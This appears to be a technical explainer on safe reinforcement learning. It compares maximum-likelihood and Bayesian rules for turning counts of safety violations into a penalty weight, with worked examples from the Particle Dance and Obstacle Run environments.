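# Setting the penalty weight in safe reinforcement learning from observed violations: maximum-likelihood and Bayesian calibration

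## Safety limits, penalties and what over-satisfying a limit means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives it rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harmful behaviour. For example, a delivery robot might be rewarded for speed but have a limit on how often it bumps into people. The two aims usually conflict. Many algorithms combine them into a single score, the reward minus a penalty for harm, and need a weight that sets how much the penalty counts. Finding that weight by hand takes many training runs, so a common alternative is to adjust it during training according to how often the learner has broken the limit so far.

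An algorithm can turn such a record into a weight in at least two ways. It can use the fraction of safe runs as its estimate of the true rate, or it can calculate how confident to be, given the record, that the true rate is high enough. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) compared the two in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*. The first method, which ignores uncertainty, was more cautious, in that it kept the safety rule more often than required and earned less reward.

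### Return, cost and two kinds of limit

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the learner picks an action in each situation. An episode is one complete run. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, and the cost is a number that measures how badly the episode broke the safety rule, with zero meaning it did not. In Particle Dance, one of the two test environments that Belzner and Wirsing built, an agent follows a randomly moving particle for 50 steps. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the two. Coming closer than 0.1 counts as a collision, and each collision beyond a permitted number adds to the cost. A policy that stays very close to the particle therefore earns a high return but collides often.

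The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit *d*. The usual task is to maximise expected return while keeping expected cost at or below *d*.

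*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost is natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure. It fits badly where a single bad episode is the harm. Suppose the limit is an average of ten units per episode. One policy incurs a cost of ten units in every episode, while another incurs none in 99 episodes and a thousand units in the hundredth. Both meet the limit exactly, so the limit can't distinguish between them. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) describes this kind of limit as offering no guarantee against tail violations. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) put the chance that an episode exceeds such a limit at about 50%, "roughly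 speaking". That figure suits costs that spread evenly around their average, but it can be far off for lopsided costs. The second policy, for example, exceeds ten units in only one episode in a hundred.

A chance constraint limits the probability of violation directly. Belzner and Wirsing require that the cost be zero with at least a given probability. The satisfaction rate is the probability that an episode under a given policy satisfies the safety rule. The required rate, *p_req*, is the lowest satisfaction rate the specification allows, which is 0.85 in Particle Dance. A worst-case limit is stricter and must hold under every possible disturbance, but Peng and colleagues consider it overly conservative and usable only where the disturbances have known bounds.

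The two kinds of limit are related but not equivalent. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the chance constraint as an expectation. Each episode scores 1 if it stayed safe throughout and 0 otherwise, and the average score is the satisfaction rate. Methods for expected cost can then be used on the chance constraint, but the score depends on the whole episode instead of adding up step by step, so *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on a summary of the episode so far as well as on the current state.

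An ordinary expected-cost limit can also stand in for a chance constraint. If cost counts violations, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of them, so holding the expected number at 0.15 guarantees a satisfaction rate of at least 0.85. But this limit is stricter than necessary when violations cluster. For example, a policy might collide five times in one episode out of ten and never in the others. Its satisfaction rate is 0.90, above the required 0.85, yet its expected count is 0.5, more than three times the substitute limit. A learner under the substitute limit has to become safer than the specification requires, and the limit's formulation causes this excess, not the penalty weight. Peng and colleagues describe this kind of conservatism in earlier work that constrained a lower bound on the probability of safety.

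### The penalty weight as a price

Searching only among policies that respect the limit is awkward, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge:

return − λ × (cost − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

The factor λ is the Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight. While λ stays fixed, the term λ*d* is constant and does not affect which policy scores best, so the learner can maximise return minus λ times cost. The multiplier sets how much return is subtracted for each unit of cost. If it is too low, the learner commits violations freely. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learner with too high a multiplier becomes overly conservative and earns little return. The documentation of the software library OmniSafe, *Lagrangian Methods*, warns about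 both errors.

Belzner and Wirsing express the same trade in shares. Each policy update gives a share *w* to return and 1 − *w* to cost:

*w* × return − (1 − *w*) × cost

Dividing by *w* does not change which policy is best, and leaves return minus (1 − *w*)/*w* times cost. The penalty weight λ is therefore (1 − *w*)/*w*, which means *w* = 1/(1 + λ). Return weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 give penalty weights of 1, 0.25 and 4. As *w* falls to zero, the penalty weight grows without bound, and when *w* is zero, return has no effect on the update. Spoor and colleagues use the same conversion to give cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − *w*.

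Two details can mislead a reader who compares papers. First, Belzner and Wirsing use λ for the return weight, so their λ falls as the penalty weight rises. Their algorithm weights return by λ and cost by 1 − λ, but they also print a formula that gives return its full weight and cost a weight of 1 − λ, which would limit the ratio of cost weight to return weight to 1. Second, they rescale the returns and costs of each batch of episodes to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before applying the weights. Equal weights therefore trade one standard deviation of cost against one standard deviation of return, not one collision against one unit of distance.

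### What over-satisfaction costs

In an invented example, a learner can choose among three policies, receives a penalty of 10 for each episode that breaks the rule, and must follow the rule in at least 85% of episodes.

| Policy | Return | Satisfaction rate | Expected cost | Score at price 0.5 | Score at price 2 | Score at price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0.65 | 3.5 | **8.25** | 3 | −4 |
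| Balanced | 8 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 7.25 | **5** | 2 |
| Timid | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 4 | **3** |

The bold policy scores highest when the penalty weight is below 1, the balanced policy when it is between 1 and 3, and the timid policy when it is above 3. In terms of the weight *w* on return, the balanced policy scores highest when *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5. With a penalty weight of 4, a learner keeps the safety rule in 95 of 100 episodes when 85 would be enough, and gives up 3 of the 8 units of return it could have had. This is over-satisfaction, which means keeping the rule more often than required and losing return as a result.

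Over-satisfying a safety limit can be a fault when it lowers return, because someone who sets the limit at 0.85 has declared that safety beyond that point is not worth any return. Someone who disagrees should set a higher one. Spoor and colleagues repeat a remark from earlier work that safety requirements saturate, meaning that improvement past the threshold does not make a system any safer. This is true of a specification, but it is hard to believe literally of collisions, since 5 in 100 is plainly better than 15 in 100.

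On a plot of return against satisfaction rate, the policies that no other policy beats on both form the return–safety frontier, or Pareto frontier. It shows the best return available at each level of safety. All three policies in the table lie on it, so the timid policy is the right one for a required rate of 0.95, not a result of poor learning. A learner can also end up below the frontier, with less return than it could get at the same level of safety. In that case the problem is in the optimisation, and a different weight may not fix it.

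When the frontier is plotted with cost instead of satisfaction rate on the horizontal axis, its slope gives the penalty per unit of cost at which a learner will move along it. Moving from timid to balanced gains 3 units of return for 1 unit of cost, and moving from balanced to bold gains 2 units of return for 2 of cost. Where the curve is steep, even a small excess of safety sacrifices a lot of return, but where it is flat, a large excess may sacrifice almost none. Spoor and colleagues traced frontiers for eight benchmark tasks and found that the steepness varied within a single task. How much a given excess of safety matters depends on where the limit falls.

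### Complementary slackness

At its optimal value, the multiplier is what economists call the shadow price, the return gained by loosening the limit by one unit. If loosening the limit would gain nothing, the multiplier should be zero. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* derive this for limits that do not hold with equality. The general rule, called complementary slackness, is that at the optimum either the multiplier is zero or the policy meets the limit exactly.

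*KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) sets out the argument in general form. Let *R** be the return of the best policy within the limit *d*, *C** its cost, and λ* the correct penalty weight. Suppose that strong duality holds, meaning that at λ* the highest Lagrangian score of any policy is exactly *R**. The best policy scores *R** + λ*(*d* − *C**), which therefore cannot exceed *R**. Since neither λ* nor *d* − *C** is negative, their product must be zero. The correct weight can therefore be positive only if the best policy's cost equals the limit. On these assumptions, a learner that settles well inside its limit and still has a positive penalty weight has a badly set weight.

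*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through the case of a factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget of 31.35. The exact solution uses the whole budget, earns 186.4, and has a shadow price of 1.20. A learner that adjusted its own price settled at 1.40, emitted 28.44 and earned 178.4. A price above the shadow price is expected to leave budget unused and lower the return, but this result is weak evidence of that, because the standard error on the learner's emissions is 3.60 and the unused budget is only 2.91. At the shadow price, the unused budget is worth about 3.5 of the 8 units of lost return, and the survey attributes part of the gap to simulated runs that stopped early.

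A policy can also exceed a safety limit without giving up reward. In Obstacle Run, Belzner and Wirsing's other environment, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid, loses a point per step, and has to avoid a moving obstacle. A fast crossing leaves less time for a collision, so the policies with the highest reward are also fairly safe, and the learner easily exceeded the required rate of 0.90. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the limit, the right penalty weight is zero and exceeding the limit sacrifices no reward. Obstacle Run comes close to this case, but episodes with violations still earned more reward than episodes without.

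The rule rests on strong duality, which is not obvious in reinforcement learning because return is not a concave function of the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved it for limits on expected discounted cost in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that policies may be randomised, and that some policy stays strictly inside the limit, which is Slater's condition. (Bossens and Nitanda (2025) derive complementary slackness from the same condition in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.) The key step in the proof is to show that any two policies can be combined into a third whose return and cost are weighted averages of theirs, which makes the set of achievable returns and costs convex. Neural networks cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues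 show that the resulting duality gap shrinks as the network gets better at approximating them.

If the required rate in the table were 0.90, no single policy would meet it exactly. The timid policy would exceed it, with a return of 5, but tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the balanced and timid policies would give a satisfaction rate of 0.90 and a return of 6.5. Belzner and Wirsing look for deterministic policies, which rules out the coin toss, and a deterministic learner here would over-satisfy the limit at any penalty weight that satisfied it. This effect probably explains little of the excess in practice, because a neural network's parameters vary continuously and the gaps between neighbouring policies are probably small.

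A more serious mismatch is that Belzner and Wirsing penalize the number of violations in an episode but limit the share of episodes with any violation. They chose the count because it gives the learner a finer signal than a yes or no. In the table, every episode with a violation receives the same penalty, so the average penalty rises and falls with the share of such episodes. Elsewhere, a heavier penalty might only reduce the number of collisions in episodes that still have at least one, leaving the satisfaction rate unchanged. The multiplier is then still useful for tuning, but it is no longer an exact shadow price of the limit.

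Strong duality can also fail when the environment's probabilities are uncertain and the policy must work under the worst of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap that closes only when the range of possible probabilities narrows to a single value.

### Randomness in the world and ignorance of the rate

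We have so far treated the satisfaction rate as known, but a learner can only estimate it from counts of good and bad episodes. Those counts reflect two kinds of uncertainty.

The particle in Particle Dance accelerates at random, so the same policy will collide in some episodes and not in others. This randomness in the world is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data do not remove it. The required satisfaction rate allows for it, since a rate of 0.85 tolerates a violation in 15 episodes out of 100. Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's ignorance of its own satisfaction rate, and it shrinks with more data. If 17 of 20 episodes keep the rule, the observed fraction is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.08. If 1,700 of 2,000 do, the fraction is the same but the standard error is about 0.008. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make this point about event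 rates in physics, where people often classify the shrinking error bar as aleatoric. It is epistemic because it describes the estimate of the rate, while the randomness of each event is unchanged.

Haußmann and colleagues split the variance of a future outcome into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. At a rate of 0.85, the total variance in whether the next episode will keep the rule is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. If the learner's belief about the rate has a standard deviation of 0.08, as after 20 episodes, the epistemic part is 0.08², or 0.0064, which is about 5% of the total. Uncertainty about the rate therefore hardly matters for predicting the next episode, but it is the only source of uncertainty in deciding whether the true rate is above or below 0.85.

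The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues note that a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ignorance that no amount of data from the usual source can remove, but that one observation from another source would resolve. This is a practical concern for a learner whose policy keeps changing, because episodes collected under an earlier policy may reveal little about the current one.

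Belzner and Wirsing specify both a required rate of 0.85 and a required confidence, *c_req*, of 0.98, which is how sure the learner must be that its policy meets the required rate. The confidence requirement changes what counts as too much safety. A policy with a true rate of exactly 0.85 will seldom produce counts that justify 98% confidence that its rate is above 0.85. To reach that confidence in a reasonable number of episodes, the policy has to be somewhat safer than 0.85, and it gives up some return as a result. In Particle Dance, however, the rule with a confidence requirement stayed only just above 0.85, and the rule without one exceeded it by more, which is the opposite of what this reasoning would suggest.

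## From counted violations to a weight: the two rules

The formulas behind the two rules partly explain this reversal. Both use the same record of *n* = *s* + *v* episodes, of which *s* satisfied the safety rule and *v* violated it. Both produce a return weight *w* between 0 (only cost counts) and 1 (only return counts).

### The maximum-likelihood rule

If the true satisfaction rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, any particular sequence of *s* safe and *v* violating episodes has probability *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᵛ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of *p* that makes this probability largest, which is *s*/*n*. Belzner and Wirsing compare the estimate with the required rate and rescale the difference:

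*w* = max(0, *s*/*n* − *p_req*) / (1 − *p_req*)

Suppose 880 of 1,000 episodes were safe and the required rate is 0.85. The estimate is 0.88, which is 0.03 above the requirement, and *w* is 0.03/0.15, or 0.2.

The same formula has a more telling form. Whenever *w* is positive, it equals

*w* = 1 − *v* / ((1 − *p_req*) × *n*)

The denominator is the number of violations that the specification allows in *n* episodes, so *w* is the unused share of that allowance. In the example, 120 of the 150 allowed violations occurred, so *w* is 0.2. Return gets half the weight when the learner has committed half the violations it was allowed, which is a satisfaction rate of 92.5% whether the record holds 40 episodes or 60,000.

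Belzner and Wirsing print the estimate as *s*/*N*, but elsewhere in their paper *N* is the number of episodes in one batch, which is 20. Their *s* accumulates over the whole of training, so the printed fraction would exceed 1 after 21 safe episodes. The sensible reading is *s*/*n*, with both counts running from the start of training. If *s* counted only the safe episodes in the latest batch, the rule would be much noisier, and *w* could take only four values: 0 for 17 or fewer safe episodes out of 20, then 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for 18, 19 and 20.

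### The Beta distribution and why updating only adds counts

The estimate *s*/*n* does not reflect the number of episodes behind it, but a Bayesian calculation does. The calculation starts with a prior, a probability density over all possible satisfaction rates that describes the belief before any data. It then uses the counts to update the prior to a posterior, the density that describes the belief after the data.

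The Beta distribution is convenient for this. It is a family of densities on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β:

density at *p* = *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With α = β = 1, both exponents are zero, so the density is flat and every rate is equally plausible. A larger α moves the density towards 1, a larger β moves it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower.

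Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data, *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᵛ, and rescales the result. The Beta density has the same form, so the multiplication only adds exponents, and a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + *s*, β + *v*) posterior. A prior with this property is called conjugate. A program that uses one can update the posterior by storing only two running totals, without numerical integration. The order of the episodes doesn't affect the result, so early episodes count as much as recent ones.

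Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, illustrate the updating with a simulated coin that lands heads with probability 0.84. Starting from the flat prior, after 1,000 tosses and 860 heads, almost all of the posterior lies between 0.825 and 0.90. After 5,000 tosses and 4,232 heads, the posterior is visibly narrower. Their procedure stopped at 14,775 tosses, when the posterior probability of an interval 0.02 wide passed 0.999.

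The same tosses can test the two weighting rules, because a coin with a true rate of 0.84 would fail a requirement of 0.85. After 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.86 by chance, so the maximum-likelihood rule gives return a weight of 0.07. The Bayesian rule gives it zero, because the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.85 is about 0.80, far short of the required 0.98. After 5,000 tosses, the estimate has fallen to 0.846 and the posterior probability to about 0.23, so both rules give return a weight of zero.

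### The Bayesian rule

Belzner and Wirsing use the flat prior, so the posterior is Beta(*s* + 1, *v* + 1). The confidence, *c_sat*, is the share of the posterior that lies above the required rate. The weight then has the same shape as before, with confidence in place of the estimated rate and required confidence in place of required rate:

*w* = max(0, *c_sat* − *c_req*) / (1 − *c_req*)

A positive weight again equals the unused share of an allowance, but here the allowance is the maximum acceptable probability that the policy falls short. With *c_req* = 0.98, that maximum is 0.02. After 880 safe episodes out of 1,000, the posterior probability that the policy falls short is 0.0036, which is 18% of the allowance, so *w* is 0.82.

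*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) had already used the posterior Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1), where *f* counts failures, to decide when to stop simulating a finished system. The test ends once the posterior mass above or below the required rate reaches the required confidence. Belzner and Wirsing feed the same number back into learning, but their weighting ignores how far the confidence falls short. A confidence of 0.979 and a confidence of 0.01 both produce *w* = 0, and the learner then works on cost alone.

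### Confidence as a coin-tossing probability

No integral is necessary to find *c_sat*, because it equals a binomial probability:

*c_sat* = probability of at most *s* successes in *n* + 1 trials with success rate *p_req*

NIST's *Incomplete Beta Functions* lists the general identity, which can be explained using sorted random numbers. If *n* + 1 numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the (*s* + 1)th smallest follows the Beta(*s* + 1, *v* + 1) distribution. It is above *p_req* if and only if at most *s* of the numbers are below *p_req*. Each number has probability *p_req* of being below *p_req*, so the count of numbers below it follows a binomial distribution with *n* + 1 trials and success probability *p_req*.

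When every episode has been safe, the formula simplifies to *c_sat* = 1 − *p_req*^(*n*+1). After 20 safe episodes, the confidence is 1 − 0.85²¹, or 0.967, and the weight on return, *w*, is still zero. After 23 the confidence is 0.9798, just below the threshold. After 24 it is 0.983, and *w* rises to 0.14. A single violation at any point raises the minimum from 24 episodes to 36. A stricter requirement also raises it. With no violations, the minimum is 37 episodes when the required rate is 0.90, as in Obstacle Run, and 389 when it is 0.99.

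The identity also places *c_sat* next to a more familiar quantity. A one-sided *p*-value is the probability of a record at least as good as the one observed if the true rate were exactly *p_req*. For *s* safe episodes, that is the probability of *s* or more successes in *n* trials. One of NIST's recurrence formulas gives the link:

1 − *c_sat* = *p_req* × P(*s* or more) + (1 − *p_req*) × P(more than *s*)

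The first probability is the *p*-value, and the second is the same tail probability excluding the observed count. The posterior doubt is a weighted average of the two, so it is slightly smaller than the *p*-value. For 20 safe episodes out of 20, the *p*-value is 0.039 and the doubt is 0.033. For 880 out of 1,000, they are 0.0037 and 0.0036.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) shows that the classical Clopper–Pearson confidence limits are also quantiles of Beta distributions. Statisticians call these limits exact because their coverage never falls below the stated confidence level. The lower limit comes from Beta(*s*, *v* + 1), which has one success fewer than Belzner and Wirsing's posterior. A learner that used this limit at the same 98% level would need 25 safe episodes in a row instead of 24. In practice, the Bayesian rule is therefore close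 to a standard significance test, at the 2% level, of the hypothesis that the policy is no better than required.

### The two weights side by side

The table applies both rules to ten records, with *p_req* = 0.85 and *c_req* = 0.98. The weights come from unrounded confidences.

| Safe episodes | Observed rate | *w*, maximum likelihood | *c_sat* | *w*, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.850 | 0 | 0.389 | 0 |
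| 20 of 20 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.967 | 0 |
| 24 of 24 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.983 | 0.14 |
| 40 of 40 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.33 | 0.907 | 0 |
| 94 of 100 | 0.940 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.79 |
| 860 of 1,000 | 0.860 | 0.07 | 0.803 | 0 |
| 880 of 1,000 | 0.880 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 51,240 of 60,000 | 0.854 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| 51,600 of 60,000 | 0.860 | 0.07 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

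With few episodes, the maximum-likelihood rule is the riskier one. After one batch of 20 episodes without a violation, it drops cost from the update altogether, although a policy with a true violation-free rate of exactly 0.85 would produce such a batch about one time in 26. The Bayesian rule still gives return zero weight at that point. The Bayesian rule becomes riskier when there are many episodes. At 880 violation-free episodes out of 1,000, the weights correspond to a penalty weight of 4 under maximum likelihood and about 0.22 under the Bayesian rule. At 51,240 out of 60,000, the penalty weights are 36.5 and 0.18. Belzner and Wirsing's runs in Particle Dance lasted 60,000 episodes, so the bottom of the table applies to most of their training.

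Two rows have the same observed rate, 0.86, but one covers 1,000 episodes and the other 60,000. The maximum-likelihood weight is 0.07 in both, while the Bayesian weight rises from 0 to 1. The observed rate is one percentage point above the requirement, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 episodes but is almost impossible to explain that way in 60,000.

Suppose instead that the observed rate stays at 88% as the record grows. The maximum-likelihood weight stays at 0.2, while the Bayesian weight is zero until roughly 600 episodes, passes 0.2 by about 650 and reaches 0.82 at 1,000. The Bayesian rule therefore stops being the more cautious of the two after fewer episodes when the policy has exceeded the safety requirement by a wider margin.

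The next table gives the fewest safe episodes that produce a weight of at least one half.

| Episodes so far | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | impossible |
| 28 | 26 | 28 |
| 50 | 47 | 49 |
| 100 | 93 | 94 |
| 120 | 111 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 925 | 877 |
| 10,000 | 9,250 | 8,583 |
| 60,000 | 55,500 | 51,204 |

The columns meet at about 120 episodes, which is six batches of 20 out of the 3,000 in a Particle Dance run. For larger records, a good approximation to the Bayesian column is

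rate for half weight ≈ *p_req* + 2.33 × √(*p_req* × (1 − *p_req*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error of the observed fraction when the true rate equals the required one. 2.33 standard errors correspond to a confidence of 0.99, halfway between 0.98 and 1. The formula gives 87.6% at 1,000 episodes and 85.3% at 60,000, and it approaches 85% as the number of episodes grows, whereas the maximum-likelihood rule gives 92.5% for any number of episodes.

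The two rules differ in how large a surplus of safe episodes, beyond the number the required rate demands, they need to give return half the weight. The maximum-likelihood rule needs a surplus of 75 after 1,000 episodes and 4,500 after 60,000, while the Bayesian rule needs 27 and 204. The maximum-likelihood surplus grows in proportion to the number of episodes, *n*. The Bayesian surplus grows roughly with the square root of *n*, as chance fluctuations in the count do.

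A rule can also use the surplus without dividing it by anything. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes one such rule, which it credits to Zhang and colleagues (2024), for a search that tries only settings it estimates to be safe. A parameter controls the size of this set of settings, and the set becomes more conservative when violations are too frequent. The update multiplies the excess violation rate by the number of steps so far, which gives the number of excess violations. An excess of one percentage point therefore has ten times the effect after 1,000 steps as after 100, whereas under the maximum-likelihood rule the effect would be the same.

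### Steepness, and how much of the difference is Bayesian

The Bayesian weight also changes much more abruptly than the maximum-likelihood weight. With 1,000 episodes, it is 0 if 873 are safe and 0.90 if 882 are, while the maximum-likelihood weight rises only from 0.15 to 0.21. With 60,000 episodes, the Bayesian weight rises from 0 to 0.9 as the observed rate of safe episodes goes from 85.30% to 85.42%, so the rule is close to an on–off switch. The maximum-likelihood weight rises by the same amount between 85% and 98.5%.

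Belzner and Wirsing call the maximum-likelihood rule naive and present their comparison as showing "the necessity of computing confidence". But switching rules changes two things at once: whether the calculation accounts for the amount of data, *n*, and how far above the requirement the policy must be before return gets much weight. Neither change requires a prior. The naive rule ignores *n*, but ordinary maximum-likelihood statistics could account for it. A program could divide the distance between the maximum-likelihood estimate and 0.85 by the standard error, then look up the matching confidence in a table of the normal distribution. For 880 out of 1,000, the distance is 2.66 standard errors, which gives a confidence of 0.996 and a weight of 0.80, against 0.82 from the Beta posterior. For 51,240 out of 60,000 both methods give a weight of 0.85, and for 20 out of 20 both give zero.

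### What the prior and the required confidence change

A flat prior is fairly pessimistic about a demanding requirement, since before the first episode it gives a probability of only 0.15 to a satisfaction rate above 0.85. It also pulls early estimates down. Zuliani and colleagues give the posterior mean as (*s* + α)/(*n* + α + β), so 17 safe episodes out of 20 have a posterior mean of 18/22, or 0.82. This is why the confidence in the first row of the table is 0.389, even though the observed rate equals the required one.

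The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common alternative that adds half an imaginary episode of each kind instead of a whole one. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either the interval based on this prior or the Wilson interval for small samples. With 20 safe episodes out of 20, the Jeffreys prior gives a confidence of 0.990 and a weight of 0.49, where the flat prior gives a weight of zero. The weight *w* becomes positive after 17 safe episodes with the Jeffreys prior, compared with 24 with the flat prior. With 880 safe episodes out of 1,000, switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior only raises the weight from 0.82 to about 0.84. Setting both imaginary counts to zero makes the posterior mean equal to *s*/*n*, the maximum-likelihood estimate, but the posterior is then improper until the record contains both a safe episode and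 a violation.

An imaginary episode in the prior has the same effect on the weight as a real one. Starting from 880 safe episodes out of 1,000, one more safe episode raises the Bayesian weight from 0.82 to 0.83, while one more violation lowers it to 0.77. The violation has the larger effect because, at a required rate of 0.85, violations are rarer than safe episodes and so carry more information. A designer who suspects that the policy is unsafe can add a few imaginary violations to the prior, and their influence fades as real episodes accumulate.

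Priors can also encode real knowledge. Zuliani and colleagues tested whether a simulated engine controller avoided fuel cut-offs with at least a given probability. In one configuration, their test needed 710 simulations with a flat prior and 255 with a prior concentrated near the true answer. In another, the concentrated prior reduced the number only from 1,626 to 1,463. They obtained the concentrated priors by first estimating the answer with further simulations, so the net saving was smaller than these figures suggest. Choosing a useful prior is harder for a learner, because its satisfaction rate changes as it learns and knowledge about the initial policy may later mislead it.

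The required confidence *c_req* is the other setting that the maximum-likelihood rule does not have. Here *p_req* stays at 0.85 and the prior is flat.

| *c_req* | Safe episodes in a row before *w* leaves zero | *w* after 20 of 20 | *w* after 880 of 1,000 | Rate for half weight at *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 86.9% |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 87.2% |
| 0.98 | 24 | 0 | 0.82 | 87.6% |
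| 0.99 | 28 | 0 | 0.64 | 87.9% |

Raising *c_req* from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the length of the opening safe run, but it raises the rate needed for half weight by only one percentage point at 1,000 episodes and about an eighth of a point at 60,000. The required confidence therefore mostly affects the learner's early behaviour. Late in training, the point where the Bayesian rule begins to favour return depends almost entirely on *p_req*.

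## The experiments that compared the two rules

Belzner and Wirsing ran both rules inside their own learning algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES). The maximum-likelihood learner differed from the Bayesian one only in the two lines that turn the counts of safe and violating episodes into the return weight *w*. Any difference in the results should therefore come from *w* or from chance.

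### How SNES updates a policy

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms calculate how a small change in each parameter of the network would affect the score. An evolutionary strategy skips that calculation, tries random changes and moves the policy towards the ones that scored well. With the settings that Belzner and Wirsing used, one round of SNES has six steps:

1. Make 20 copies of the current policy and add random noise to every parameter of every copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.
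2. Run each of the 20 variants for one episode and record its return and cost.
3. Add the episodes with zero cost to the count of safe episodes, and the others to the count of violations.
4. Calculate *w* from the counts, using one of the two rules.
5. Rescale the 20 returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and do the same with the 20 costs.
6. Score each variant, multiply its noise by its score, add up the 20 results and move the policy a small step in that direction.

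In symbols, the last step is

change in parameters = α/(σ*N*) × Σ [*w* × *R* − (1 − *w*) × *C*] × *ε*

The sum runs over the *N* = 20 variants. *R* and *C* are a variant's rescaled return and cost, *ε* is its noise, σ = 0.1 is the noise level, and α = 0.01 is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the variant's score. The policy moves towards variants with positive scores and away from those with negative scores.

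Suppose 880 of the first 1,000 episodes were safe, which gives *w* = 0.20 under maximum likelihood and 0.82 under the Bayesian rule. One variant in the next batch follows the particle boldly, with a return 1.5 standard deviations above the batch average and a cost one standard deviation above. With *w* = 0.20, its score is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, so the policy moves away from it. With *w* = 0.82, its score is 1.23 − 0.18 = 1.05, so the policy moves towards it.

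The rescaling in step 5 discards some information about how bad the violations were. If exactly one episode in a batch of 20 breaks the rule, its rescaled cost is about 4.4 whether it had one excess collision or ten. A policy with a satisfaction rate of 0.95 produces such a batch about 38% of the time, and a batch without any violation about 36% of the time. In a batch without violations, every cost is zero, and the rescaling as printed divides zero by zero. Programmers usually avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which would make the cost term zero for that round. A Bayesian learner whose first batch had no violations would then not change its policy, because *w* is still zero at that point. After a second batch without violations, *w* would jump to 0.94.

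The training episodes also come only from the noisy variants. SNES runs the unperturbed policy only in separate checks, every 1,000 episodes. The noise is large compared with the parameter updates. If the scores were unrelated to the noise, one round would move each parameter by only about 0.002. The satisfaction rate in the counts can therefore differ from that of the policy someone would deploy. It isn't clear which rate would be higher, since noise could make an agent stray from the particle as easily as run into it.

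### Particle Dance

The agent and the particle move in a square four units wide. They start at rest, at random positions in the central quarter of the square, which puts them about one unit apart on average. At each step the particle accelerates at random and the agent chooses its acceleration. Both have the same limits on acceleration and speed. The policy is a neural network with eight inputs (the two positions and velocities), 32 hidden units and two outputs.

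The network has no memory and doesn't receive the number of collisions so far, so the policy can't take more risks while it still has a permitted collision left than after it has none. It must follow the particle in one way that is safe often enough over a whole episode.

Belzner and Wirsing show a sample episode from an agent trained without any safety limit. The agent had no collisions, and its return was about −15 over 50 steps, which means an average distance of 0.3, or three times the collision distance. Part of that distance comes from the approach at the start. An agent can therefore follow closely without colliding in a lucky episode, but the particle's random acceleration makes close following risky on average.

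An untrained agent, however, is usually safe because it has not yet learned to approach the particle. Particle Dance runs therefore tend to start with a good safety record and a poor return, and the learner must learn how much safety it can give up.

In the main experiment, Belzner and Wirsing trained the Bayesian version five times for 60,000 episodes, with either one or four permitted collisions per episode. The stricter limit gave a lower return, as expected if return and safety conflict. The proportion of safe episodes ended just above the required 0.85, and the confidence stayed above the required 0.98 for most of the training. Episodes that exceeded the collision limit earned higher returns than safe ones.

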